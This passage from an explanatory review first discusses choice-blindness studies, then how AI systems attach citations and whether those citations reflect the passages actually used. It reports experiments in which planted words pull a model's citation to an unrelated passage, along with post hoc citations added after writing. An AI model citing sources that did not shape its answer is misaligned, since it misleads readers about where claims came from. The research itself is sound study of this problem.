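| Switches identified afterwards | 277 of 328 (84%) | 80 of 184 (43%) |
| Unreported switches identified afterwards | 115 of 138 (83%) | 20 of 68 (29%) |
| Average number of wrong picks per person | 0.7 | 1.9 |

Excluding a few ambiguous trials, people later identified 135 of the 206 switches they had let pass (66%). In the first experiment, they estimated on average that they had noticed seven of the eight switches.

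They also gave ordinary reasons for keeping quiet. Of 13 people who reported some switches but not others, 11 said they thought they had pressed the wrong key, and seven suspected a fault in the experiment. Ten people never reported a switch, yet they identified about as many afterwards as everyone else. Nine of these ten had assumed that the wrong pictures were part of the experiment, and eight said they had made up reasons for the picture on the screen.

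Grassi and colleagues call these made-up reasons confabulation. But a person who knowingly explains the wrong picture is playing along, not confabulating. This also weakens the original experiment a little. If someone says they chose a woman for her dark hair when they had chosen a different woman, that explanation is certainly false, but their words alone can't show that they believed it.

The pupil measurements are harder to interpret. Pupils widened more on switched trials than on unswitched ones, whether or not the participant said anything. In the first experiment, people neither reported nor later identified the switch on only 16 trials, from 11 people, too few to tell whether pupils widened on those trials as well. In the second experiment, pupils did widen on such trials. These people may have noticed the switch and then forgotten it, or their bodies may have reacted to a mismatch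 they weren't aware of. Rieznik and colleagues propose roughly the second explanation. Pupil size predicted whether a trial was switched with 66% accuracy in one experiment and 61% in the other, but it predicted whether the participant would report a switch no better than chance.

The marked sheets are better evidence than the pupils, but they do not directly record what people noticed at the time. Someone might remember the picture on the screen and realise only later, on seeing the pair again, that they had preferred the other one. The test also misses some switches that people did notice. In the experiment with faces, people marked only 53% of the switches they had already pointed out aloud.

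### What is left of choice blindness

Grassi and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not fully apply to sleight of hand. Their participants saw eight switches rather than three, and became more likely to speak up as the switches accumulated. Only 10 of the 41 people in the first experiment (24%) reported the first switch, which is much closer to the original 13%, but 31 of the 41 identified it afterwards. People can easily attribute a wrong picture on a screen to a slip of the finger or a bug. A card that someone has just slid across the table is more convincing, and may persuade people that they have misremembered. Anyone who suspects a trick would also have to accuse the experimenter in person.

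Johansson and colleagues did ask people afterwards, and even then no more than 26% of the switches were detected. Grassi and colleagues reply that strangers' faces are hard to remember, and the poor scores in their own second experiment support this. The original figure probably leaves out some people who noticed a switch and said nothing. It is less likely that most people noticed and kept quiet, since many were surprised when they learned of the trick, and some at first refused to believe it.

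Another possibility is that people forget what they chose. In *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*, Sagana, Sauerland and Merckelbach (2014) asked 88 people to rate how sympathetic they found 20 faces on a ten-point scale. They then showed participants three of their ratings changed by three points, and participants detected 40.5% of the changes. After a break, the researchers revealed that some ratings had been altered and asked participants for their original ratings.

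People recalled their exact rating for 46% of the altered faces and 46% of the unaltered ones. They gave the false rating as their own only 2.7% of the time. Those who had missed a change remembered the original slightly less often than those who had caught it (43% against 52%), but the difference was not statistically significant. The false ratings did affect recall, as recalled ratings differed from the originals by 0.53 points for altered faces and 0.27 for unaltered ones. Some people may also have rated the faces afresh instead of recalling their ratings. Still, most could come close to their original rating once they knew they had a reason to try. Either they had not compared the false rating with what they remembered, or they had noticed the difference and ignored it.

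The experiments show that people often give reasons for an option they rejected, but not that everyone who does so missed the switch. The rates of 13% or 22% measure how often people object, and the share who are fooled must be smaller than the share who stay silent. The difference seems to depend on the material and the setting. With colour photographs on a screen, only 7% of switches went both unreported and unidentified.

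The best evidence that some people are sincere is their later behaviour. Participants who were only humouring the experimenter would have had little reason to change their voting intentions, as many did in Sweden, or to hold a different political attitude a week later. Grassi and colleagues suggest that such people knowingly changed their minds, and some may have. But when the Swedish researchers revealed the trick, some voters who had stuck to their original intention were relieved. One said, "I'm not a social democrat after all!" That voter must have believed the false score until then.

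## At what point do AI systems attach their sources?

Researchers in a choice blindness experiment know what a person chose because they recorded the choice before switching it. The nearest equivalent for an AI citation is a record of the order in which the system fetched documents, wrote the answer and attached the citation markers. Developers mainly use three orders.

Google's documentation includes the sentence "Spain won Euro 2024, defeating England 2-1 in the final." A model trained after that match may have learned the result in training, and a web search will find many pages that confirm it. The sentence and its citation marker can therefore look the same under all three designs.

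| Design | When passages enter the model's input | When the system adds the marker | Post hoc citation? | Could the passage have shaped the sentence? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cite while writing | Before writing | During writing | No | Yes |
| Write, then search | Not before writing | After writing | Yes | No |
| Read, write, then cite | Before writing | After writing | Yes | Yes |

A "yes" in the last column means only that the passage was available. The model may still have written the result from memory.

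### Citing while writing

A system of this kind first searches for something like "UEFA Euro 2024 winner". Software gives each result an identifier and pastes the results into the model's input. The model writes the sentence about Spain, followed by the identifier of one of the match reports. Software then turns that identifier into a link.

OpenAI's *Citation Formatting*, a guide for developers, describes the method. The model encloses each source's identifier in special characters and can add line numbers to point to the exact text. OpenAI recommends particular characters because they closely match the ones in its models' training, and warns that unfamiliar formats lead to more errors. The guide's sample code then extracts the markers from the finished answer. The code checks that each identifier has the right form, but not that the source exists or supports the sentence, so developers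 must add those checks themselves.

Most of the instructions OpenAI suggests giving the model concern how to write the markers and where to put them. Some concern support, such as a rule to cite only sources that directly back up the text. One, to cite any search results the model uses, concerns where the information came from. But under an optional rule, more than half of the citations should come from widely recognised, authoritative outlets. A model following that rule might take the score from a fan site and cite a national newspaper that reports the same score.

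Anthropic (2025) sells developers a similar feature called Citations. It splits their documents into sentences and passes them to Claude with the user's question. Claude then cites these sentences in its answer. Anthropic describes the citations as references to the exact sentences and passages that Claude "uses to generate responses", but the procedure ensures only that the cited sentences were in Claude's input, not that Claude used them to write the answer.

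Yu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *C2-Cite*, argue that models learn in training to treat a citation marker such as "[1]" as a generic placeholder, with only a weak connection to the document it stands for. They say this is why some markers point to the wrong document or to none.

### Writing first and searching afterwards

In post hoc citation, the model receives only the question and writes from parametric memory that Spain won. The system then runs a search based on the finished sentence, finds a match report that agrees, and attaches a link to it.

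RARR, the historical model for working in this order, revises a text after a language model has written it. Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2025), in *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation*, describe it as adding a verification step for each claim. Revision can give one sentence two origins. If the model had written that Spain won 3-1, and the system corrected the score to 2-1 from a match report, the "2-1" would come from the report and the rest of the sentence from the model's memory.

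In 2024, a Google help page described a "double-check" button in the Gemini chatbot, which searched the web for content similar to, or different from, the statements in a finished answer. When the search found similar content, Gemini highlighted the statement in green and offered a link as a post hoc citation. Google warned that this link was "not necessarily what the Gemini app used to generate its response". Gemini highlighted statements in orange when the search found content that seemed to differ.

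By October 2026, Google's help page was titled *View related sources from Gemini Apps* and no longer described the button. Google now tells users that the links may include content "related to parts of Gemini's response". It does not say that Gemini drew on this content to write the response, although users open the links with a button labelled "Sources".

### Reading first and citing last

Anthropic chose this order for Claude's Research feature, which it described in *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025). An agent is a model that carries out a task in several steps, using tools such as web search. A lead agent plans the work, sends other agents to search, and uses their findings to write the whole report without citations. A separate citation agent then finds the places that need a source and adds the markers. According to jc-aiwiki, an online summary of the prompts Anthropic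 has published, the citation agent may not change the text, and the system rejects its work if even the spacing differs.

Although these citations are post hoc, they can still be faithful, because the searching agents collected their material before the lead agent began to write. But the citation agent can't tell from the text whether a sentence came from those findings or from the lead agent's memory. It also can't edit the report, so it can't correct a claim that the sources contradict, as a revising system could.

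Google sells the citing step as a separate service. According to Google Cloud's *Check grounding with RAG*, a developer submits a finished text and up to 200 reference passages. The service treats each sentence as one claim, looks for passages that fully support it, and returns citations and an overall score between 0 and 1 in less than half a second. The text can come from a language model or a person. If a football fan typed the sentence about Spain from memory and submitted it with a match report, the sentence would get the same citation as one a model had copied from the report.

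Google Cloud illustrates the service with two passages about the film *Titanic*. The sentence "It starred Brad Pitt and Kate Winslet" gets no citation because only half of it is true. In another example, "It was released in 1997" gets a citation to a passage whose only date is 1912, when the ship sank, even though the other passage gives the film's exact release date. This may be a mistake in the documentation. If it is real output, a step that exists only to check support picked the wrong passage.

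Yu and colleagues describe methods that wait until the answer is finished and then trace its sources through signals inside the model, rather than by comparing texts. One such signal is the model's attention patterns, which record how heavily it weighted each part of its input. These methods are post hoc in that they run after the answer is written, but they look for evidence of what the model drew on.

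### Products with a mixed or unclear order

Some products combine these designs, and others leave the order unclear. The sentence about Spain comes from Google's guide for developers on connecting Gemini to its search engine. The model decides whether a search would help, runs one or more queries, processes the results and writes an answer. The developer receives the answer with annotations, each linking a stretch of text to a web address. In the example, the sentence about the final links to Al Jazeera, and the next one, about Spain's record fourth title, links to UEFA. Google states that the model handles searching and citing automatically, but does not specify whether the model produces the annotations as it writes or a later step adds them, so these citations may or may not be post hoc.

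Google's search engine also shows AI-written summaries called AI Overviews. In its guide for website owners, Google explains that its systems retrieve web pages, generate a response from them, and show links to pages that support it. Google's earlier wording, in *AI features and your website*, added that its models identify more supporting pages "while responses are being generated". The system may therefore have found some of the linked pages only after writing the sentences they support.

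Outsiders may learn more as regulators take an interest. The *Publisher conduct requirement* (2026), which the UK's competition regulator, the CMA, imposed on Google, covers information about how Google selects content for attribution and monitors the accuracy of its attributions. In November 2026 Google published *Attribution and Factuality in Search Generative AI Features*, a page for website owners on how it chooses and checks links.

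### Which order produces better citations?

Saxena and colleagues compared four methods that cite while writing with four that cite afterwards. Nearly all eight used the small open model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The simplest methods used only a prompt, others added retrieval or special training, and the most advanced worked in several stages. The researchers tested both groups on the same four datasets: ALCE (general questions with short documents), LongBench-Cite (general questions with long documents), REASONS (scientific sentences that need a reference) and FEVER (factual claims to verify).

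Each dataset comes with a list of the right citations. Precision is the share of a system's citations that are on the list, and recall is the share of the listed citations that the system finds. Saxena and colleagues combine the two into a score they call correctness:

correctness = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

This differs from citation correctness as defined earlier, because a page that supports the statement but isn't on the list counts as a mistake. The second main measure, coverage, is the share of listed citations that appear in the response.

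| Dataset and method | Correctness, citing while writing | Correctness, citing afterwards | Coverage, citing while writing | Coverage, citing afterwards |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| ALCE, basic retrieval | 32% | 34% | 34% | 62% |
| ALCE, advanced | 21% | 42% | 37% | 75% |
| LongBench-Cite, basic retrieval | 17% | 9% | 58% | 78% |
| LongBench-Cite, advanced | 12% | 12% | 65% | 78% |
| REASONS, basic retrieval | 28% | 27% | 80% | 81% |
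| REASONS, advanced | 27% | 26% | 97% | 99% |
| FEVER, basic retrieval | 77% | 67% | 70% | 75% |
| FEVER, advanced | 94% | 77% | 27% | 74% |

The basic retrieval rows give the fairest comparison because their two methods are the most alike. Citing afterwards produced higher coverage on all four datasets, though by only one point on REASONS. Correctness was about the same on two datasets and clearly lower on the other two. The advanced methods differ in more than timing. The one that cites while writing has the model reason step by step, while the one that cites afterwards retrieves evidence repeatedly and verifies each citation. That verification may explain the large lead on ALCE for citing afterwards.

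Saxena and colleagues recommend adding citations after the answer is written for most high-stakes uses, and citing while writing for tasks such as strict claim verification, where precision matters most. Their results are less clear-cut than this advice. They define coverage and recall in almost the same way, yet the advanced method that cites afterwards scored 75% for coverage and only 32% for recall on ALCE, so it isn't clear what coverage measures.

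They also conclude that retrieval consistently improved citations, whichever way the system cited. But on ALCE, citing afterwards without retrieval scored 88% for correctness, with perfect precision, and adding retrieval cut the correctness score to 34%. They do not explain the drop. Their printed prompt for citing afterwards without retrieval has the model answer and insert citations in a single reply, so that condition may not have separated answering from citing.

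Two annotators from a university library also judged 100 outputs for each method and dataset. The sources supported every claim in 78% of outputs when the system cited afterwards, compared with 69% when it cited while writing. Citations that were invented or lay outside the dataset's collection appeared in 37% of outputs when the system cited afterwards and 41% when it cited while writing. These averages include methods that didn't look anything up, so they are a poor guide to how commercial search products perform.

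None of these measures tests what caused a statement. In FEVER and REASONS, the dataset supplied the claim or sentence before any method cited a source for it, so the citation could not show how a system had produced the statement.

### Checking deployed products

People outside a company can check its citations by comparing each claim with the page it links to. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026), an audit of the live product, examines the fidelity of the overviews' claims, when the overviews appear, how good their sources are and how they affect publishers. The audit covers what users see, which an experiment on a small open model can't. But auditors who have only the finished answer and its links can't edit a passage and run the same question again. They can measure citation correctness, but they have to rely on the company's account of when the system attaches its sources.

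Companies often publish narrower figures about their own citations. Anthropic reports that its Citations feature improved "recall accuracy" by up to 15% over most systems that developers built themselves. Its customer Endex, a financial software firm, reported that invented sources and formatting problems fell from 10% to zero. Neither figure gives the share of claims that the cited pages support.

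### What readers make of the markers

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) tested whether citations make people trust an answer more. They invited 303 people to ask ChatGPT ten questions each, on any topic, and to rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Depending on their group, participants saw zero, one or five citations.

The researchers' software, not ChatGPT, added these citations. It took ChatGPT's finished answer, searched Google for relevant pages and attached the top results. Some participants instead saw random links, which the software had found for other people's questions. Even the relevant citations were post hoc, so they could not have shaped the text.

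Answers without citations received an average rating of 7.73, compared with 8.10 for answers with one citation and 8.17 for those with five. The difference between one and five citations could be due to chance. After adjusting for participants' backgrounds, Ding and colleagues estimated that relevant citations raised trust by 0.39 points compared with no citations, and that random citations raised it by 0.27 points less, or about 0.13 points.

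Ding and colleagues conclude that even random citations increase trust, but the increase they estimate is small, and their published analysis doesn't test whether it differs from zero. The analysis also treats all the ratings as independent, although each person gave about ten, which makes the results look more certain than they are. The evidence that relevant citations increase trust is stronger.

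Participants checked citations in 193 of the 1,976 answers that had them, or about 10%, and 83 of the 197 people who saw citations checked at least one. These counts are generous, because holding the mouse over a citation marker to display the web address counted as a check, even if the participant didn't open the page.

People gave lower ratings to the answers they checked. Ding and colleagues describe this as a decrease in trust when participants checked, but the result is a correlation. According to their own theory, people monitor what they already doubt, which suggests that the distrust came first. Consistent with this, participants who checked a random citation did not trust later answers any less. Checking may still have cancelled the benefit of a random citation, since answers whose random citations people had checked averaged 7.55, not significantly different from the 7.73 for answers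 with no citations.

A reader could recognize a random link if its web address was about an unrelated subject. A relevant link was harder to identify as post hoc because the page fitted the answer, and nothing on the screen showed that ChatGPT had finished writing before it searched.

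## How does a model decide which passage to cite?

When a retrieval-grounded system writes a citation marker, its input usually contains several passages, and the model has to choose which one to cite. Readers hope it will cite the passage that the sentence came from. Experiments since 2024 suggest that a few matching words can lead the model to cite a passage, even if that passage is about something else.

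### Planting words in the wrong document

Suppose a model answers a question and cites document 1, and somebody then copies a few words of the answer into a document on another subject. Document 1 still supports the answer and the other document still doesn't, so the citation should not change. In 2024 Wallat and colleagues tested this on Command R+, a large model that Cohere trained to answer from retrieved documents, in an experiment called the planting test. The later version, *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2025), gives fuller counts and adds a check on the method.

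The researchers used 1,444 questions from Natural Questions, a collection of real users' questions that can be answered from Wikipedia. The model, Command R+, received five passages with each question. It attaches its citations to particular words in the answer, typically spans of two to four tokens. When the researchers asked who played Apollo Creed in *Rocky*, it answered "Carl Weathers" and cited documents 1 and 2. They then added a page about Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address, with "Carl Weathers" added at the end, in the middle of a sentence. The model gave the same answer but cited the Nixon page as well as documents 1 and 2.

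Wallat and colleagues planted statements in random documents retrieved for other questions and in two kinds of document from the original five: those the model had judged relevant but not cited, and those it had cited for a different statement in the same answer.

| Where the words went | Planted documents | Old statement reappeared | Planted document cited for it | Share of reappearances |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
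| Random document | 1,344 | 936 | 116 | 12% |
| Relevant but uncited document | 702 | 476 | 273 | 57% |
| Document cited for something else | 829 | 525 | 290 | 55% |

The old statement reappeared in only 63–70% of the new answers. Wallat and colleagues discarded the other answers because, without the statement, there was no citation for it to compare. The last column therefore leaves out about a third of the cases. As shares of all the planted documents, the three results are 9%, 39% and 35%.

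Wallat and colleagues' summary, that up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness, is misleading. The 57% is the share of planted documents that the model cited when the statement reappeared. It doesn't measure how many citations in ordinary answers, where nobody has tampered with the input, point to a passage the model didn't use.

Wallat and colleagues also checked whether the planted documents contained enough information to answer the question. They took the cases where the model had cited a planted document and asked again with only that document in the input. The model produced the original statement in 14–21% of these cases, compared with roughly 30–40% when it had documents it had originally cited. They conclude that most of the planted documents did not contain the claim. That is plausible, but the comparison is noisy, since the model usually didn't reproduce the statement even with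 the original documents. They had also expected the rate for planted documents to be close to zero. The model may have answered from parametric memory, or it may have taken the planted name as a hint.

### The same test with a control

Editing the input can change a model's output for reasons unrelated to the planted words, and Wallat and colleagues did not run the same inputs without those words. In September 2026, Khan and Bhuyan added this control and repeated the test on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They gave the model five numbered passages and told it to end each sentence with exactly one citation. They then took the four consecutive words with the most letters from the sentence and appended them to a passage that the sentence had not cited.

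In one example, Khan and Bhuyan asked the model who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*. It answered Heath Ledger and cited passage 1, from an article about Ledger that mentions the role. Passage 4 summarised the plot of a Batman cartoon and mentioned neither Ledger nor the film. Khan and Bhuyan then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the end of passage 4 and asked again. The model gave a practically identical answer but cited passage 4 instead, although passage 1 was still in the input.

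To find out how many such citations the planted words cause, Khan and Bhuyan calculate an attributable rate:

attributable rate = P(cites the passage | words planted) − P(cites the passage | no words planted)

For passages like the one about the cartoon, the second term is zero by design. The software always chose the most probable next token, so the same input always produced the same answer. Removing the four words restores the original input and so the original answer, which did not cite that passage for that sentence. Khan and Bhuyan also planted words in passages from other questions, each of which replaced one of the original five. For these passages they had to measure the second term, and models cited the foreign passage in only 17 of 7,625 cases when it contained no planted words.

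The table gives the attributable rate for retrieved passages that the sentence did not cite. The first three datasets use Wikipedia, and RAGTruth uses other web pages. The models in the last three columns are versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct that other researchers trained further.

| Dataset | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Natural Questions | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
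| QAMPARI | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
| HAGRID | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
| RAGTruth | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

Khan and Bhuyan put the rate for Qwen on Wikipedia questions at roughly one citation in seven, which fits two of the three datasets. Like the 57% for Command R+, this is how often a citation moved when someone planted words to attract it. The low rate on RAGTruth shows how much the result depends on the material. RAGTruth's answers are longer and come from a different kind of source, and Khan and Bhuyan can't say which difference matters.

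### Passages that the answer already cites

The control makes the biggest difference when the planted words go into a passage that the answer already cites for another sentence. If a citation anywhere in the new answer counts, Qwen cited these passages in 79–90% of cases with the planted words and 100% without them. Planting the words therefore made Qwen less likely to cite the passage, by 10 to 21 percentage points. Both rates are high because Khan and Bhuyan chose passages that the answer already cited, so the 79–90% figure can't be used on its own to measure the effect of the planted words.

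Wallat and colleagues' 55% also comes from documents that the answer already cited, but this doesn't explain the figure, because they counted a planted document only if the model cited it for the planted statement. When Khan and Bhuyan count the same way, the rate without planted words is practically zero, and the attributable rate is between 10.6% and 19.7%. Only the 10.6% figure, for RAGTruth, comes from enough questions to be reliable.

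Much of the 55% is therefore probably a real effect of the planted words, but it's impossible to tell how much without a control. Command R+ often changed its answer when the input changed, and some of its citations may have changed for the same reason. Wallat and colleagues also kept only the cases where the old statement reappeared, which adds to the uncertainty. Khan and Bhuyan found that their four words came back in 60–74% of answers even when nobody had planted them, because the model tended to repeat itself.

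Different citation rules may partly explain the gap between 55% and 11–20%. Command R+ cited three documents per statement on average, so it could add the planted document and keep the others, as it did with Carl Weathers. Qwen could cite only one passage per sentence, so it had to drop its original choice to cite another. This explanation is only a guess, because the studies also used different models and ways of choosing the planted words.

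### What it means when a citation moves

Both studies interpret a citation that moves to the planted document as a sign of post-rationalization, in which the model answers from parametric memory and then looks for a passage with matching words. The tests provide good evidence for the second step. In the Joker example, the model cited a passage with four matching words over an article that supported the sentence, so the citation was not a reliable record of where the sentence came from.

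They provide no such evidence for the first half. The model could have read in passage 1 that Ledger played the Joker, or known it from training, then written the sentence and chosen the marker by comparing words. Either way the citation might move to the cartoon, so the planting test shows that a marker can follow matching words, but not that the answer came from memory.

Khan and Bhuyan point out that the model may instead have been clumsily following instructions when it cited passage 4. The prompt told it to answer using only the passages, and after the planting, passage 4 did contain the words of its answer. They suggest checking a sample of cases by hand to see how often this explanation fits, but have not done so. They also always put the planted words at the end of the passage, so part of the effect may come from the words' position.

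### Rewarding correct answers

Developers increasingly use reinforcement learning to train models to search. The model tries many answers, and training makes the behaviour that earns a reward more likely. In the version Khan and Bhuyan studied, a program gives a reward if the final answer matches a reference answer. They asked whether a model that learns to find correct answers this way also learns to cite the right passages.

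Khan and Bhuyan tested Search-R1, ReSearch and R-Search, three search agents that other groups had trained from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Because all three started from the same model, the researchers could compare each agent with that original. They turned off the agents' searching and gave every model the same five passages.

None of the agents did clearly better than the original model on any dataset. The differences ranged from 1.6 percentage points better to 4.3 points worse, and all but one could be due to chance. The exception was R-Search on RAGTruth, where the citation moved 3.0 points more often. R-Search was worse on all four datasets, but the difference on RAGTruth was no longer significant when citations anywhere in the answer were counted, or when the planted words were in an unrelated passage.

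This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because the study could reliably detect only differences of about 7 percentage points or more. The original model's rate on Natural Questions was 14.0%, so an agent would have had to halve it for the study to reliably detect an improvement. The 95% confidence interval for Search-R1 on that dataset runs from 6.9 points better to 4.2 points worse, so a considerable improvement is still possible. On RAGTruth, the original rate was only 2.9%, so a 7-point improvement was impossible, although the estimates there were more precise.

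The test conditions were also unfamiliar to the agents, which had learned to search several times before answering but now couldn't search at all. An agent that chose its own passages might cite them differently. Search-R1 also replied "I don't know" to 52% of the QAMPARI questions, compared with 37% for the original model, so the two models' citations came from somewhat different sets of questions.

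Even so, this training probably didn't improve citations much. An agent that finds the right answer but cites the wrong passage still earns the full reward. R-Search was also rewarded for steps in its search, but none of the three agents was rewarded for citing the passage it had used. Khan and Bhuyan suggest building the planting test into training, with a penalty whenever a citation follows the planted words. That would teach a model not to follow planted words when it cites, but researchers would need a different test to find out whether its citations had become more faithful in general.

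There is some evidence that a more specific reward can work. In *Beyond Correctness*, Xu and colleagues (2025) added rewards for faithful reasoning to the training of search agents. The agents' reasoning became significantly more faithful, while their performance on seven question-answering benchmarks stayed about the same. The rewards were for search and reasoning steps that fitted together, not for citing the passage the agent used.

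### Inside the model

Van Dort and Heuss looked inside Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for the parts that determine whether it writes a citation, whereas the planting test changes the input and looks at the output. They gave the model simple factual questions, each with a single document, such as "Kampala is the capital of Uganda" from the earlier example. They told the model to cite the document if it was relevant, and otherwise to answer from its own knowledge without a citation.

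In activation patching, the method they used, researchers copy an internal value from a run with a relevant document into a run with an irrelevant one. A score measures how far this brings the citation back:

score = (D<sub>patched</sub> − D<sub>irrelevant</sub>) / (D<sub>relevant</sub> − D<sub>irrelevant</sub>)

Here *D* is the model's preference for opening a citation with a bracket over ending the sentence with a full stop. If *D* is 4 with the relevant document, −4 with the irrelevant one and −2 after patching, the score is (−2 + 4) / (4 + 4) = 0.25, so the copied value accounts for a quarter of the difference. The researchers also patched in the other direction to see which values the model needs in order to cite.

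The process begins in the network's first layer, where the model processes "Uganda" in the document and passes the result to "Uganda" in the question. The question is worded identically in both runs, but copying the internal value at that one word in the question from one run to the other was enough to restore or remove the citation. Van Dort and Heuss take this as a sign that the value records whether the same name has already appeared in the document.

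Many components in the middle layers then contribute. Disrupting just one of them removed more than 60% of the tendency to cite, but restoring just one typically recovered only 10–30%. This suggests that the model needs several signals together before it will cite. In the later layers, these signals combine to make either the bracket or the full stop more likely.

Van Dort and Heuss then strengthened or weakened the components they had found. When the model had failed to cite a relevant document, multiplying the components' output by 1.2 produced the missing citation in over 90% of cases and hardly affected the answers. When it had cited an irrelevant document, multiplying the output of the most important components by 0.6 removed 9 of 13 citations. These results confirm that the components affect citing, but part of their effect seems to be on how much the model cites overall. Across the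 full set of questions, strengthening them produced more correct citations and slightly more citations of irrelevant documents.

Strengthening the same components had some effect on harder questions that require several documents. Van Dort and Heuss tested the model on 6,808 such questions and counted how often it cited all the required documents and no others. The rate rose from 0.1% to 2.4%, so nearly all the answers still had the wrong set of citations.

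Van Dort and Heuss found that the internal values at the word "Kampala", the model's answer, were not among the main causes of the citation. We would expect them to be if the model cited the document because it had taken "Kampala" from it. The researchers suggest that the model may decide whether to cite by matching names, in a process that runs alongside the one that produces the answer.

That goes somewhat further than their evidence. They also report a cluster of effects at the last words of the answer, where the earlier signals come together, and describe a correct answer as necessary for a citation. They did not trace how the model produced "Kampala", so they can't tell whether that process overlaps with the one that chooses the citation. Their irrelevant documents differed from the relevant ones in both the name in the question and the answer. A document that mentions Uganda but not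 its capital would better test whether a matching name is enough. Like the planting test, their experiment doesn't show whether the answer came from the document or from memory.

### What newer models cite

Command R+ dates from 2024, and Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B are small models of about the same age. Later studies have not repeated the planting test on newer models, but several have changed the passages in other ways and recorded what the models cited. Much of this work aims to help companies get their websites cited.

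Matching words still seem to affect which source a model cites. In *What Gets Cited*, Vishwakarma, Kumar and Jamidar (2026), of the software company Sprinklr, gave six models, including GPT-5.2, pairs of product reviews that differed in only one respect and recorded which review each model cited first. When one review lacked key words from the question, the other had about 6 to 40 times the odds of being cited first, depending on the model. The effect was statistically significant in at least four of the six models. The researchers replaced all the brand names with invented ones, so the models could have remembered little or nothing about these products. Citations can evidently follow matching words when the model has no remembered answer to justify. Preferring a source that uses the question's words is also often sensible, though not when the source is a cartoon summary with four stray words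 at the end.

The order of the passages affects which ones some models cite. Chen and Koudas (2026), in *What Drives AI Citations?*, showed two small models eight real sources for each of 100 questions and rotated the order. GPT-5.4 nano cited a given source in 60% of answers when it came first and in 43% when it came last. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite cited it in 57–59% of answers wherever it appeared. Vishwakarma and colleagues' models nearly always cited the first of the two reviews, but most answers cited only one source, and the researchers counted only the first source cited in each answer.

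In *CITECHOICE*, Selvam and Ghosh (2026) tested the larger GPT-5.4. They saved the model's own web searches, changed one thing in the results, and had the model write its final answer again. When two documents supported the same fact, moving one above the other made the model 7.9 percentage points more likely to cite it in the main experiment, but made no difference in a second set of 56 pairs.

Layout had a clearer effect. Selvam and Ghosh rewrote one document in each pair twice, once as continuous prose and once with headings and lists. The structured version received about half a citation more per answer than the prose version, and the other document in the pair lost almost no citations. The two versions contained the same facts but not exactly the same words, so layout may not be the whole explanation. When Selvam and Ghosh kept the prose word for word and only split it into a list with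 one sentence per line, the results were inconsistent.

They also had GPT-5.4 write 120 of the answers again with nothing changed. In 15% of cases, it cited a document it had previously left out or left out one it had previously cited. Anyone who runs the planting test on a model like this will need Khan and Bhuyan's control, because the rate without planted words may not be zero.

What a model learned in training can also affect which sources it cites. Chen and Koudas asked the model behind their ChatGPT tests, GPT-5.4 nano, which websites and brands it would recommend for each question without searching. With search on, its odds of citing a page from one of those websites were 1.6 times its odds of citing another page at the same position in its search results. This is a correlation, and well-known websites may simply have better pages.

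The model's memory begins to influence citation during the search, before there are any passages to choose from. When GPT-5.4 nano would have recommended a brand from memory, it included that brand in its search queries in 67% of cases, compared with 11% otherwise. All 22,315 links it cited came from its own search results, so it was not adding links from memory. But some of those pages may have appeared only because its queries included a brand from memory.

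## Does the answer depend on the passage it cites?

The planting tests showed that a few matching words can move a citation marker to an unrelated passage. They did not show whether the model needed any passage to write the sentence. Researchers test this by removing a passage or changing its content.

### Taking a passage away

Suppose someone asks a retrieval-grounded system which day a small museum closes. One passage in its input comes from the museum's website, and the model writes "The museum is closed on Tuesdays." In the removal test, researchers delete that passage, keep everything else the same, and calculate how likely the model now is to write the same statement:

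score = log p(statement | all passages) − log p(statement | all passages except the one removed)

In *SelfCite*, Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025) measure how much the log probability of a statement falls when the cited passage is removed from the input but the question and the earlier part of the answer stay. They call this score the probability drop. If the probability falls from 0.8 to 0.1, the score is about 2.1, using natural logarithms. A score of about 0.7 means that removing the passage halved the probability, and a negative score means that the statement became more likely without it.

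The table shows four cases with invented numbers. In the second and third, the input also contains a tourist board's page that gives the same closing day.

| What the researchers remove | Probability before | Probability after | Score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| The museum's page, the only one that gives the day | 0.80 | 0.10 | 2.08 |
| The museum's page, leaving the tourist board's | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.03 |
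| Both pages | 0.80 | 0.10 | 2.08 |
| A page saying that Berlin is the capital of Germany | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.01 |

A high score is good evidence that the statement depended on the passage, but a low score is much harder to interpret because the model may have either ignored the passage or read it and had another way to reach the same answer.

*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) describes another way to get a misleadingly low score. Suppose a model takes a birth year from a passage and writes "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old." When researchers delete the passage to test the second sentence, the first is still in the input, so the model can work out the age from it. Deleting text can also change the meaning of what remains. If one sentence says that Charlie lives in New York and the next says that "he" sometimes visits San Francisco, then without the first sentence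 "he" may seem to refer to somebody else.

### When several passages give the same fact

Documents often state the same fact in several places. In *One Fact, Many Places*, Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026) studied questions about long PDF documents in which earlier researchers had marked where each answer appears. For a question about the share of voters who saw more mudslinging than in past elections, the marked location is a chart on page 7 showing 92%. The same percentage also appears in the text of that page and in a chart and a sentence on page 34.

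In the main sample, 19.5% of questions had a copy of a necessary fact outside the marked location. Copies were most common in financial reports, where 14 of 26 questions in a larger sample had one. Claude, an AI model, did the labelling, and two people who checked some of its work found copies it had missed. The corrected rate is 30–33%, but the correction is based on only 15 questions.

Yuan and colleagues then gave four models six pages at a time and covered facts with grey boxes. They took the questions a model had answered correctly with nothing covered and counted how many it still answered correctly with the boxes in place.

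| Model | Correct answers tested | Still correct with the marked location covered | Still correct with every known copy covered |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 29 | 86% | 31% |
| InternVL3-8B | 26 | 77% | 31% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 32 | 94% | 53% |
| Qwen3-4B (text only) | 25 | 76% | 20% |

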